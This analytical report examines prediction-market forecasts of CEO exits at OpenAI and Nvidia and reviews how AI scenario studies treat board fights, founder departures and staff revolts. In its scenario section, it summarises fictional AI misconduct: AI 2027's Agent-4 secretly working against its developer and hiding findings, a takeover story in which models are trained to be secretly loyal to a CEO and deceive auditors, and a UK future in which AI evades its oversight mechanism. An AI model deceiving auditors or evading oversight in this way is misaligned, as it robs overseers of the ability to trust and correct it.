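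Traders also gave Shear a 68% chance of still being chief executive at the end of that Sunday, 26 November, which left at most a 32% chance that Altman would replace him by then. They gave Altman a 55% chance of returning by the end of December, so they must have seen at least a 23% chance that he would return after 26 November. Traders understood that the staff letter made Altman's return much more likely, but they expected the directors to hold out longer than they did.

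Manifold users also bet 1.7 million units of play money on why the board had dismissed Altman. They could add their own answers, and many overlapped, which at first made the prices nearly meaningless. Traders eventually favored the explanation that the directors thought Altman had manipulated them to get rid of Helen Toner. Tasha McCauley's later testimony confirmed that this was one of several reasons. Traders were also right to doubt the Q* explanation.

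In early December 2023, Manifold traders expected Ilya Sutskever to stay at OpenAI but stop leading the Superalignment team. Astral Codex Ten called this combination confusing. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, so traders were right that he would stop leading the team but wrong that he would stay at the company.

### Metaculus questions on OpenAI's leadership

Metaculus forecasters answered several questions about OpenAI's leaders, but their final probabilities reveal little about their foresight:

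- Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* attracted 179 forecasters and resolved Yes. The final forecast was 99%.
- Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman leave OpenAI (again) before 2025?* (2024) opened in February 2024, attracted 48 forecasters and resolved No. The final forecast was 0.1%.
- quinoa (2024), in *How many people will step down of OpenAI’s Executives*, asked about departures over the following two weeks. The question opened on 26 September 2024, a day after Mira Murati announced her exit, and attracted 21 forecasters. Metaculus annulled it.

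A 0.1% forecast that Altman would leave by the end of the year is easy to make in the last days of December. A forecast from February, when eleven months remained, would be more useful.

### What traders thought of Altman's chances

Contracts on Altman's exit usually run to the end of a calendar year, so their prices should fall as the deadline approaches even if the risk stays the same. To compare prices from different dates, a forecaster can convert each one into a chance per year by assuming a constant hazard rate. Suppose a contract costs 29 cents with 259 days left. Traders then think Altman has a 71% chance of lasting 259 days. At the same rate, his chance of leaving within a full year is

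1 − 0.71^(365/259) ≈ 38%.

The table applies this conversion to prices from 2025 and 2026. The Kalshi prices come from Kalshi's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO this year?* for 2025 and from Solflare's *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?* for 2026. The Polymarket prices come from Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?* for April and Polymarket's *Which CEOs will be out before 2027?* for August.

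| Date | Platform | Chance of exit by year-end | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kalshi | 15% | About 20% |
| 4 March 2026 | Kalshi | 20% | 24% |
| 18 April 2026 | Polymarket | 27.5% | 37% |
| 25 April 2026 | Polymarket | 21% | 29% |
| 8 June 2026 | Kalshi | 16% | 27% |
| 15 August 2026 | Polymarket | 8% | 20% |

The April 2026 figures are probably too high as estimates of the long-run risk. Elon Musk's lawsuit, which threatened Altman's position, was about to go to trial, and some traders may have expected most of the year's risk to come from the verdict. If so, it is a mistake to spread that risk evenly over time. The price was lower in June, after Musk had lost.

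Roughly 10% to 15% of large American companies change their chief executive in a typical year, mostly through planned successions. Traders therefore thought Altman was more likely to leave than an ordinary chief executive, but by August 2026 the difference was small. On the day Altman's price was 8%, Polymarket traders gave Andy Jassy of Amazon a 9% chance of leaving and Sundar Pichai of Google 7%, or about 22% and 17% a year, although neither company was in a visible leadership crisis.

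Low prices like these are probably somewhat too high. A trader who thinks Altman will stay has to pay 92 cents in August to collect a dollar at the end of December. If the platform pays no interest and the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the bet is worth making only when the true chance of an exit is below about 6%. The price can therefore stay at 8% even if the best-informed traders think the chance is 6%.

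In April 2025, forecasters on Manifold gave Sam Altman an 80% chance of still being OpenAI's chief executive at the end of 2026 and a 69% chance at the end of 2027, according to prices listed with Manifold's *Will, in a year, the new OpenAI board*. Both figures imply a 12% to 13% chance of departure per year, which is close to ordinary turnover. In March 2026, Manifold's *Sam Altman will step aside as CEO* stood at 13%, while Kalshi's price was 20%.

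The most recent price in the table is from August, before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. Altman was still chief executive in early December, when the 2026 contracts had less than four weeks left.

### What the contracts count as an exit

The contracts would pay out differently if OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back five days later, as it did in 2023. Polymarket's contract pays out if he loses the title "for any length of time," as quoted in Struct's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?*. An announcement that he will leave is also enough. Kalshi's 2026 contract would pay out too, because it counts a change to an interim chief executive. But Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) excluded interim appointments, so Murati and Shear did not count and the contract on Altman himself paid out. Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI* depended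 only on whether he would have the job at the end of 2024, so a five-day removal that ended before then would not have affected the result.

None of these contracts separates a dismissal from a planned exit. The Manifold question on whether Altman would step aside came with an argument unrelated to a board fight, which was that OpenAI needed a stock market listing to raise money and that Uber had replaced its founder, Travis Kalanick, with an experienced executive before its own listing. The price alone therefore doesn't show the probability of a board fight, and a forecaster has to estimate how much of it comes from plans like this.

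The contracts also depend on Altman's title, which can stay the same while someone else takes over the work. This happened to a considerable extent in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drew on reporting by The Verge to describe how Greg Brockman had come to run OpenAI's daily operations. Brockman gained responsibilities as other executives left:

- In April, the head of the Sora video app, the vice president for science and the technology chief for business applications left. Fidji Simo, who ran the deployment of OpenAI's products, and the chief marketing officer went on medical leave. Brockman took over Simo's product work.
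- A later reorganisation gave him almost all of the company's commercial operations.
- In July, Simo formally stepped down.
- In August, Denise Dresser left after eight months as chief revenue officer. Brad Lightcap, the long-serving chief operating officer, announced that he was leaving to start something new.

By late August Brockman answered only to Altman. Parekh considered so many departures in a short time unusual but saw them mainly as preparation for a listing. There is no public evidence that Brockman took power against Altman's will. The change still matters to anyone forecasting OpenAI's product or safety decisions, because Brockman now makes many of them. The prediction market contract on Altman did not pay out on this change, and its price fell over the same months.

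The contracts could also pay out when little had changed, for example if Altman became executive chairman and kept the final say over releases. A question about who approves the release of OpenAI's most capable model would be more useful for governance, but the platform would struggle to settle it because OpenAI rarely publishes that information.

### Jensen Huang's exit and return at Nvidia

In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and returned within eleven days, while traders bet far more on him than they had ever bet on Altman. Nvidia supplies most of the chips that AI developers use to train their models, but it is not an AI developer itself, so its leadership conflicts do not belong in a base rate for developers.

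Polymarket's contract on chief executives leaving before 2027 covered six people, but not Huang. Traders could bet on his job only after the scandal broke. On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia announced an investigation into Huang, who had told the board about an intimate relationship with a business executive. US intelligence officials had reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 10% the next day.

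Traders still expected Huang to keep his job. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on that Monday, Polymarket priced an announcement of his exit at 16% by the end of the year and 22% by the end of March 2027. These prices imply that the daily risk was about four times as high before the new year as in the three months after it. Traders evidently did not assume a constant daily risk, which would be unreasonable in the middle of a scandal.

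On Wednesday, reports alleged that Huang had also had an affair with an employee. On Thursday 12 November, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. He had led the company for 33 years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. Nvidia's shares fell roughly another 5% that morning, to about $165, while Polymarket trading on when he would leave passed $22.5 million (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite*). Huang's departure also pushed the wider stock market into a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Peck, 2026) called his departure an ouster, although it was formally a resignation.

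Polymarket opened the contract *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* that afternoon. About two days later, its traders gave him a 5.8% chance of rejoining by the end of November, 10.8% by the end of December and 31% by the end of 2027. Employees, former employees and shareholders had already signed an open letter asking for his reinstatement. But on 18 November Harvey Jones, the board's new chairman, ruled it out.

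On the evening of Sunday 22 November, traders on Polymarket still gave Huang only an 11% chance of becoming the next chief executive, just behind the Nvidia executive Ian Buck at 13%. The contract had attracted more than $11 million. President Trump then publicly called for Huang's return. Traders on Kalshi had given such a call only a 20% chance of coming before December, according to *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026). By early Monday, Huang's own price had risen to only 19%.

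Later that morning the board reinstated Huang. Nvidia said that the vote was unanimous, that the directors were satisfied with his candour, and that senior US officials had given them confidence that he posed no risk to national security. The board's investigation would continue, and a new committee would oversee national security and export controls. Huang's price on Polymarket jumped to 97%. *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% before the market opened.

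The jump in Nvidia's shares on Huang's return is the best defence of the betting markets, because it shows that professional investors were just as surprised as the bettors. Those investors had far more money at stake than anyone had on Polymarket, and if they had thought his return likely, much of the gain would have come earlier. A few people did expect it. Edwin Dorsey, a 28-year-old trader, won $927,000 on the return, according to CBS News' *Kalshi trader won $927,000 predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia*, and then bet that Huang would keep the job while Congress scrutinised him.

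### Thin trading and inside knowledge

The contracts on Altman attracted much less money than those on Huang. In April 2026 Polymarket's contract had 364 traders and $5,876 available to trade against, according to Struct. On 25 April, Orrery recorded that the price had risen 1.5 percentage points in a day on $53.34 of trading. A change on so little trading may reflect one person's mood, so forecasters have little reason to look for its cause in the news.

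Thin trading can also make prices for different dates inconsistent. On 9 November 2026, Kalshi traders gave Huang a 33% chance of leaving before July 2027, 52% before January 2028 and 54% before January 2029. These prices imply that if he was still chief executive in July 2027, he had a 28% chance of leaving in the next six months, but if he was still there in January 2028, he had only a 4% chance of leaving during that year. Such a sharp drop is hard to explain, and probably arose because too few people traded the later dates to bring the prices into line.

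The people who know most about a coming board fight are usually barred from trading on it. Kalshi's rules, as Solflare reproduces them, exclude anyone with "material, non-public information." In November 2023, the four directors who planned to remove Altman had information that would have made the price of any contract on his job far more accurate. If insiders and their confidants obey such rules, the market is fairer to outsiders, but its prices are less informative. This is a bigger problem for board fights than for elections, where campaigns, pollsters and voters all reveal information before the result.

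Some insiders may trade anyway. Shalev (2026), in *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang’s Return*, found that somebody bought 300,000 contracts on Huang within one second on Sunday 22 November, at 4:10 p.m. Eastern time. The contracts cost $39,000, or 13 cents each, and paid $300,000 the next day. Nvidia's filing dated the reinstatement to that Sunday but became public only on Monday morning. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the buyer had inside information, because someone could have made the same bet based on the open letter and Huang's ties to Trump.

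### Whether the probabilities were too low

It is tempting to conclude from Altman's dismissal that forecasters should have given it a much higher probability. Compare one forecaster who puts the chance of a removal at 20% a year with another who puts it at 5%. OpenAI's board removed Altman in the year to November 2023 and did not remove him in the three years after that. The first forecaster gave this record a probability of 0.20 × 0.80³, and the second gave it 0.05 × 0.95³. The ratio is

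(0.20 × 0.80³) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95³) ≈ 2.4.

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should now be about 70% confident in the first. The change is modest, even after such a dramatic event, because the years without one are evidence against the higher forecast.

Even a ratio of 2.4 is too high, because the count starts in the year of the dismissal, although Altman had been chief executive since 2019. Adding the three quiet years from November 2019 to November 2022 lowers the ratio to about 1.4 and confidence in the 20% forecast to just under 60%.

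A better test uses several forecasts. The table lists six whose outcomes are known or nearly known. They cover both exits and returns.

| Forecast | Date and platform | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman not chief executive at the end of 2024 | September 2024, Manifold | 7% | No |
| Altman out by the end of 2025 | April 2025, Kalshi | 15% | No |
| Altman out by the end of 2026 | March 2026, Kalshi | 20% | Not by early December |
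| Huang out by the end of 2026 | 9 November 2026, Polymarket | 16% | Yes |
| Altman back by the end of 2023 | 19 November 2023, Polymarket | 10% | Yes |
| Huang back by 30 November 2026 | About 14 November 2026, Polymarket | 5.8% | Yes |

**The prices for exits do not look too low.** One of the four exits happened. If the prices were right and the events independent, the chance of at least one was 47%. The table leaves out Altman's dismissal in 2023 because Manifold's exact price beforehand is unclear. If we include it at an assumed price of 5%, two of the five exits happened, and the chance of two or more was about 12%. This is weak evidence that traders underestimated the risk, and one of the two exits was at a chip supplier whose chief executive left over a personal scandal.

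The prices for returns look worse. Both men came back, and the listed prices implied only about a 0.6% chance of this (0.10 × 0.058). However, reporters tend to quote the lowest price before a surprise. The last known prices before each outcome, 55% for Altman and 19% for Huang, implied a chance of about 10%. Two cases are too few to be sure, but traders may have trusted the boards' decisions too much. OpenAI's directors had just hired a replacement, and Nvidia's chairman had ruled out a return. In both cases people outside the boardroom, including employees and investors, wanted the founder back and could pressure the directors. A forecaster should probably give a popular founder more than a 10% chance of returning soon after a board removes him, even when the directors insist their decision is final.

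### Forecasts of the effects

Metaculus' *Next OpenAI CEO (Sam Altman)* (2023) was one of very few attempts to forecast what a change of leader would do to AI safety. It opened the day after Altman's dismissal and asked forecasters for two probabilities that OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved superintelligence alignment, one if Altman became the next permanent chief executive and one if he did not. The difference between the two would have been a conditional forecast of how much Altman's return mattered, but only the first can be scored, because he did return. A difference also would not have shown that Altman was the cause, since a board strong enough to keep him out might have changed much else at OpenAI.

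A broader Manifold market, *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI*, was about whether people would think a year later that Altman's exit had reduced AI risk. Commenters disagreed about whether "AI risk" meant only human extinction or also more ordinary harms, and one pointed out that the dismissal could increase one and reduce the other. The creator also had to explain how the market would resolve if Altman came back, and decided to judge the whole chain of events that the dismissal set off. The price on such a question partly reflects traders' guesses about the creator's opinion.

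Share prices can measure some effects more cleanly. When Nvidia's shares rose more than 31%, investors were estimating what Huang's return was worth to them. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes the same measurement possible for an AI developer, but it covers only the effect on profits. If investors thought a new chief executive would earn more by weakening Anthropic's safety commitments, the shares would rise.

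## What AI scenarios include and leave out

Scenario studies rarely give probabilities, whereas traders have to put a price on a chief executive's departure. When a study leaves out leadership conflict, readers therefore can't tell whether it seemed too unlikely to include. They can, however, check whether each study includes a board fight, a founder's exit or a staff revolt, and whether any of these changes what happens next.

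### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the best-known scenario study, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and signed the "right to warn" letter, so the group knew first-hand how safety staff can come into conflict with a developer.

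"AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By September 2027, its model Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company and wants to stop using it. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent, China's leading developer, is only two months behind.

The turning point comes in October: "A whistleblower leaks the misalignment memo to the New York Times." The leak grows out of a conflict between safety staff and managers, though it is one person's act and not a staff revolt. It leads Congress to issue subpoenas and the White House to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to help manage OpenBrain. The White House was already nervous about the company's power, so it might have stepped in later even without the leak.

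The scenario also includes a staff revolt, described in half a sentence. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but "backs off after intense employee protests." The case is borderline because the employees pressure the government, not their own company, but it should still count because they act together to decide who runs the company, much as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. The chief executive then pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The protests therefore keep in office someone who wants to continue, but the AI Futures Project doesn't explore what a replacement would have done.

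AI 2027 mentions OpenBrain's board of directors only to say that, by September 2027, the company's employees understand their AI systems about as well as the directors understand the company. The Oversight Committee has the real power, and its vote determines which of the scenario's two endings follows. In one, "The committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4," and AI kills nearly all humans in 2030. In the other, a switch of two votes produces a 6–4 decision to slow down, and humans survive under a small group that controls the most powerful AI.

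The members disagree about a model, not about who should run the company. But an earlier board fight could have decided the vote by putting different people in two of the seats. The AI Futures Project instead says the members voted to slow down because of public pressure and their own fears.

No founder leaves OpenBrain over a disagreement. After losing the vote in the first ending, the worried safety researchers "have no recourse but to cross their fingers," though they keep looking for evidence against Agent-4. Real safety researchers in a similar position have resigned, criticised their employers in public or joined a competitor. The scenario partly explains why OpenBrain's researchers stay. AI systems have taken over most of the work, so a threat to leave carries less weight. But in June 2027, four months before the vote, research would still slow by half if all the human researchers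 left, which would give them considerable leverage if they acted together.

The scenario's treatment of dismissals is less convincing, because it seems to underestimate their effect. In May 2027 OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing that they might become whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project calls the overall loss of staff that month "only somewhat costly" because AI does so much of the work. By October, OpenBrain has only about ten researchers with experience of aligning very capable AI. In the slowdown ending it brings in several dozen more from outside, and the larger team discovers what Agent-4 has been hiding. If extra expertise can make that much difference in October, firing people who cared about safety in May was probably a serious mistake.

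The possibility of leaks also affects events in the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario. The government merges OpenBrain's American rivals into the project, and their chief executives join a leadership group "full of people with big egos and more than their share of conflicts." In March 2028 the Oversight Committee has to decide which politicians may use its AI as a campaign adviser. It gives both main parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because of "the implicit threat of whistleblowing."

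### A chief executive who takes control

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario in which one person takes over OpenBrain's AI. The scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they choose, but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. It also assumes that one company is well ahead and that its chief executive wants power. Members of the group estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, provided that AI itself does not take over first.

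The plot has four main steps:

1. In July 2027 OpenBrain's founder and chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He asks for advice from a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations.
2. In August he pretends to be investigating spies and persuades a few compliant employees to give him extra access. His AI assistants then train OpenBrain's models to be secretly loyal to him.
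3. The government creates an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but the loyal models are already designing their successors.
4. Rival chief executives, several of whom have "bad blood" with him, demand an audit. The AI deceives the auditors, and officials dismiss the rivals' remaining doubts as envy.

The scenario has no board fight, founder's exit or staff revolt. The nearest thing to a conflict is the rivals' suspicion, which changes nothing. However, the plot works only because nobody at OpenBrain challenges the chief executive in time. The board could have stopped him by dismissing him in July. A dismissal in September would probably have failed, because the company's AI would still have been loyal to him. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because the staff would not work for anyone else, and OpenBrain's board would have had the same problem with its AI systems.

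The group supports its story with evidence from a real leadership conflict. In a 2017 email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever warned against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to." He wrote it during the dispute in which OpenAI's other founders refused to give Musk control. That dispute blocked the kind of concentrated power that the scenario describes, but the scenario includes nothing like it. The omission is minor in a single story, and the AI Futures Project author called it "one plausible story among a few" in a cross-post. But a reader who wanted to prevent such a takeover would learn little from the scenario about how directors or senior colleagues could help.

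### The British government's five futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is meant to help officials test their policies. It builds five futures from six "critical uncertainties":

- **capability**, or how quickly AI improves and at which tasks it matches people;
- **distribution and model access**, or how many companies and countries lead, and who can use their models;
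- **security**, or whether AI stays under control and how far criminals and hostile states exploit it;
- **adoption**, or how widely people use AI and how much they let it do alone;
- **labour displacement**, or whether AI replaces workers or helps them;
- **global cooperation**, or how far countries work together on AI.

The office divides these into 28 narrower topics, such as data, capital and public sentiment. None is about who runs a developer or who can remove its leaders, and none of the five narratives includes a board fight, a founder's exit or a staff revolt.

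The scenario closest to a staff revolt is Take-Off, the most extreme future, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and secretly resists human control. "A leaked memo suggested the system attempted to evade its oversight mechanism," but the warning has no effect because people dismiss such concerns under the pressure of an arms race. The narrative doesn't identify who leaked the memo, so the leak cannot count as a staff revolt. In *AI 2027*, a similar leak leads to a new oversight body and possibly to the survival of humanity. Both reactions are plausible, and the outcome would depend on the people in charge and on whether employees backed up the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed work on new models over safety concerns in 2026, so leaders in a race do not always dismiss warnings.

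Two of the five futures also involve changes of control that would be hard to achieve without conflict. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have joined a partnership with the government. In Transformation Economy, two American developers have taken nearly the whole market, and some of their competitors have collapsed. The narratives describe the results but not how founders, directors and employees reacted. A leadership crisis can also lead to merger talks, as OpenAI's did with Anthropic in 2023.

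The Government Office for Science published the scenarios on 15 June 2026, four months after safety researchers resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic and four weeks after the verdict in Musk's lawsuit. It therefore had plenty of examples to draw on. It advises officials to test their plans against shocks, including "things we don't expect to happen." A sudden change of leadership at a major developer would fit this category, but none of the example shocks is a leadership conflict, so officials have to think of it themselves.

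### The Centre for Future Generations and Intelligence Rising

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that range from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The scenarios cover AI's possible effects on economic growth, geopolitics, the social contract, security and human agency. Conflict inside developers is not one of these subjects, but a narrative could still mention a resignation in passing, so this is weaker evidence of omission than the British narratives provide.

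The think tank's method may have contributed to the gap. The Centre for Future Generations borrowed an approach from the research organisation RAND for testing AI's progress against "plausible external shocks," which would include a war or a shortage of chips. A board fight starts inside a developer, so someone using this method could easily overlook it.

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which participants act for governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports lessons from 43 games over four years. The main lessons were that races to build AI were destabilising, that countries often reached agreements but struggled to make them last, that cybersecurity was critical, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI. Conflict inside a company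 is not among them.

A game may be no better than a written scenario at producing leadership conflict, even though its players can argue. Players who represent the same company usually want it to succeed, and they have no careers, shares or reputations at stake. They also can't leave to found a competitor unless the rules allow it. To learn about leadership conflict, organisers would probably have to give the players representing directors, executives and researchers separate goals.

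### The results compared

| Scenario or game | Board fight | Founder's exit | Staff revolt | Does conflict inside a developer change the path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | No, but the Oversight Committee splits 6–4 | No | Yes; protests save the chief executive | Yes; a leak leads to the committee |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | No, but the committee splits 6–4 | No | Yes; the same protests | Yes; the leak, and later the threat of another |
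| Chief executive's takeover | No | No | No | No; rivals' suspicions have no effect |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* (five futures) | No | No | No | No; people dismiss a leaked memo |
| *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (five scenarios) | Not a stated subject | Not a stated subject | Not a stated subject | Not a stated subject |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Not a main lesson | Not a main lesson | Not a main lesson | Not a main lesson |

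*AI 2027* includes leadership conflict, but the British government's scenarios leave it out. *AI 2027* can still be criticized for ignoring or underestimating some of the conflict's effects, because it doesn't follow up on the employee protests and treats the dismissals as a minor loss.

The most surprising omission is that no founder or senior employee in *AI 2027*, the takeover scenario or the British futures leaves over a disagreement and starts a competitor. Such departures have changed competition between real developers more than board fights or staff revolts have, mainly because a group of senior OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic. A new rival might matter less in *AI 2027*, where everything happens within a few years and starting a leading developer takes enormous computing power. That reasoning is weaker for a study of the years to 2030, and it doesn't apply to senior researchers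 who move to an existing rival.

### The case for leaving conflict out

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* points out that scenarios "by their very nature pick one path through the future," and that attaching a probability to each event would be awkward. Adding more uncertainties also quickly makes a study unmanageable. The first version of the British scenarios, from 2023, had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team and its experts had to cut these to 13 and then to five. A sixth uncertainty about who runs the developers would have doubled the combinations to 64.

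This is a good reason not to write a separate scenario for every possible board fight, but a weaker reason to leave board fights out entirely, since a scenario writer can test a plan with a single question. The AI Futures Project recommends asking "what if?" questions, such as "What if the CEO secretly wants to be a dictator?" A question about what would happen if the board dismissed the chief executive would be just as short.

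The group also recommends checking that everyone in a scenario acts in their own interests, unless the writer can explain why not. This check catches many unrealistic plans, but it could lead writers to overlook leadership conflicts, which often begin with a misjudgement. OpenAI's directors, for example, did not expect the staff to care much about Altman's removal. A scenario written in October 2023 in which they dismissed him, lost their seats and took him back within five days might have failed this check.

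Another defence is that one invented company can stand for whichever developer is in the lead. The AI Futures Project used OpenBrain partly to avoid singling out a real company. If a leadership crisis sets OpenAI back, Anthropic or Google can take OpenBrain's role and the story can continue. This approach works well for predicting when someone will build a particular kind of AI, provided several companies are at a similar stage of development.

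It works badly for predicting what the leading company will do with that AI. Anthropic has a trust that elects some of its directors, a nonprofit controls OpenAI, and SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, so a White House that wanted a new chief executive would face a different problem at each company. Which company leads could also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind, which the group considers closer to the real situation at the start of 2026. With so small a lead, losing an important team could put a different company in front, even if the loss barely changed when the technology arrived.

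The most ambitious defence is that trends in AI's capabilities swamp the effects of personalities. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) provides a test. Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The largest errors concerned capability and revenue:

- Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.
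- Todd, who was more optimistic about AI's progress than most forecasters, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

*AI 2027* probably underestimated revenue too. It projected $35 billion for OpenBrain in 2026, but at least one of the two real companies must have been earning at an annual rate of $50 billion or more by July.

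These results support the defence for forecasts of capability. A forecaster who had predicted every resignation at OpenAI would still have made nearly the same mistake about FrontierMath. Forecasters already underestimated progress, so treating leadership conflict as a source of delay would have made their forecasts even worse. xAI lost all of Musk's co-founders and OpenAI lost many senior staff, but the industry as a whole moved faster than expected.

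Todd's scoring is much less informative about governance. Forecasts of test scores or revenue can eventually be checked against a clear answer, but people can disagree for years about whether OpenAI kept its promise on computing power. Large errors in capability forecasts would not rule out large errors in governance forecasts.

### Where the omission matters

Capability forecasts predict what AI will be able to do and when, while governance forecasts predict who will control it, what safety rules they will follow and how many competitors they will have. Leaving out leadership conflict does little harm to most capability forecasts. The AI Futures Project thought AI might progress through 2027 up to about five times faster or slower than in its scenario, so a stage that takes 12 months in the scenario could take from 2.4 months to five years. A five-day crisis at one company, or even a delay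 of several months, is small compared with that range.

The omission matters much more for governance forecasts. Google's pledge on weapons, the end of the Superalignment team and the founding of Anthropic all depended partly on conflicts between particular people. A forecaster who knew only how fast AI was improving could not have predicted any of them.

It also matters for long-term plans. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making developers more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported. If a developer has a 10% chance of changing its chief executive each year, which is about normal for a large American company, the chance of at least one change in 14 years is

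1 − 0.90¹⁴ ≈ 77%.

Most of these leadership changes would be peaceful, but a plan that relies on a chief executive's personal promise would still have to work under a successor who never made that promise.

Some governance questions need less attention to individuals. England's Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the British scenarios to test its own plans. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how hospitals and care services could use and govern it. Who runs OpenAI matters little to most of those decisions, unless the health service depends on OpenAI's models. Who leads a developer matters far more to an official deciding whether to trust that developer's promise to pause.

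Capability forecasts can't be separated from governance forecasts when a leading developer has to decide whether to slow itself down, because the pace of progress then depends on that decision and on who is present for the vote. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes AI research 70 times faster, while the safer model that replaces it after a committee votes to slow down starts at 20 times. At first, therefore, one month of work with Agent-4 produces as much progress as three and a half months with its replacement.

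## How to model leadership conflict in a forecast

A forecast of who will control advanced AI, and under what safety rules, needs estimates of how often leadership conflicts happen and how much difference they make. The easiest kind to start with is a board's removal of its chief executive, because researchers have counted more than a thousand removals at ordinary companies, but there is only one clear case at an AI developer. A forecaster can combine the two sources, adjust the result for warning signs, and work out how much it should change a forecast about safety commitments.

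### The event and its base rate

The forecaster has to define the event first, because a small change of wording can change the count. Sam Altman's five-day removal from OpenAI in 2023 counts if the event is a vote to remove a chief executive, but not if the removal has to last three months. Researchers face the same difficulty with ordinary companies. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) compares its list of dismissals with three earlier lists and finds disagreement on 10% to 25% of cases. One earlier list treated Ray Irani's exit from Occidental Petroleum as voluntary, although large investors had been calling for change.

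The S&P 1500 is an index of large, medium and small listed American companies. Gentry and colleagues classified each exit from news reports and company filings. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, applied a fixed rule to a similar group, counting an exit as forced if the press reported a firing, or if a chief executive under 60 left without a convincing reason or six months' notice. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) gives a recent count of new chief executives, covering exits of every kind.

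Research on start-ups looks at founders. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) followed founders who gave up or lost the top job, while *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) counted founders replaced in any senior role.

| Study | Sample | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500, 2000–2018 | Dismissal for performance or personal conduct | 1,023, or about 3.6% a year |
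| Jenter and Lewellen | 20,435 years of service by chief executives, 1993–2010 | Forced exit | 619, or 3.0% a year |
| Jenter and Lewellen | 23,399 years of service, 1993–2011 | Any exit | 2,727, or 11.7% a year |
| Spencer Stuart | S&P 1500, 2025 | New chief executive | 168, or 11.2% |
| Wasserman | 212 American start-ups, late 1990s and early 2000s | Founder no longer chief executive | 50% by the third year |
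| Ewens and Marx | 11,929 start-ups with venture capital, founded 1995–2008 | At least one founder replaced | 15% over the whole period |

The 3.6% figure assumes 1,500 companies in each of 19 years. It is slightly too high, because the database also follows some companies after they leave the index.

Both dismissal rates probably miss some cases, since companies often present a dismissal as a retirement. Jenter and Lewellen found that supposedly voluntary exits were twice as common at the worst-performing companies (13.7% a year) as at the best (6.8%). They estimate that poor performance caused between 4.4% and 6.4% of chief executives to leave each year, including some who resigned before they were forced out. Other methods also give higher rates of forced exits. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* classed 39.8% of that year's departures as forced, whereas Jenter and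 Lewellen's counts imply about 24%.

Wasserman's founders left the top job much faster. If half have gone after three years, the constant yearly rate is

1 − 0.50^(1/3) ≈ 21%.

Many of them may have left willingly, so this is a poor base rate for board fights. Ewens and Marx's much lower figure covers founders in any role, and many start-ups fail before they replace anyone.

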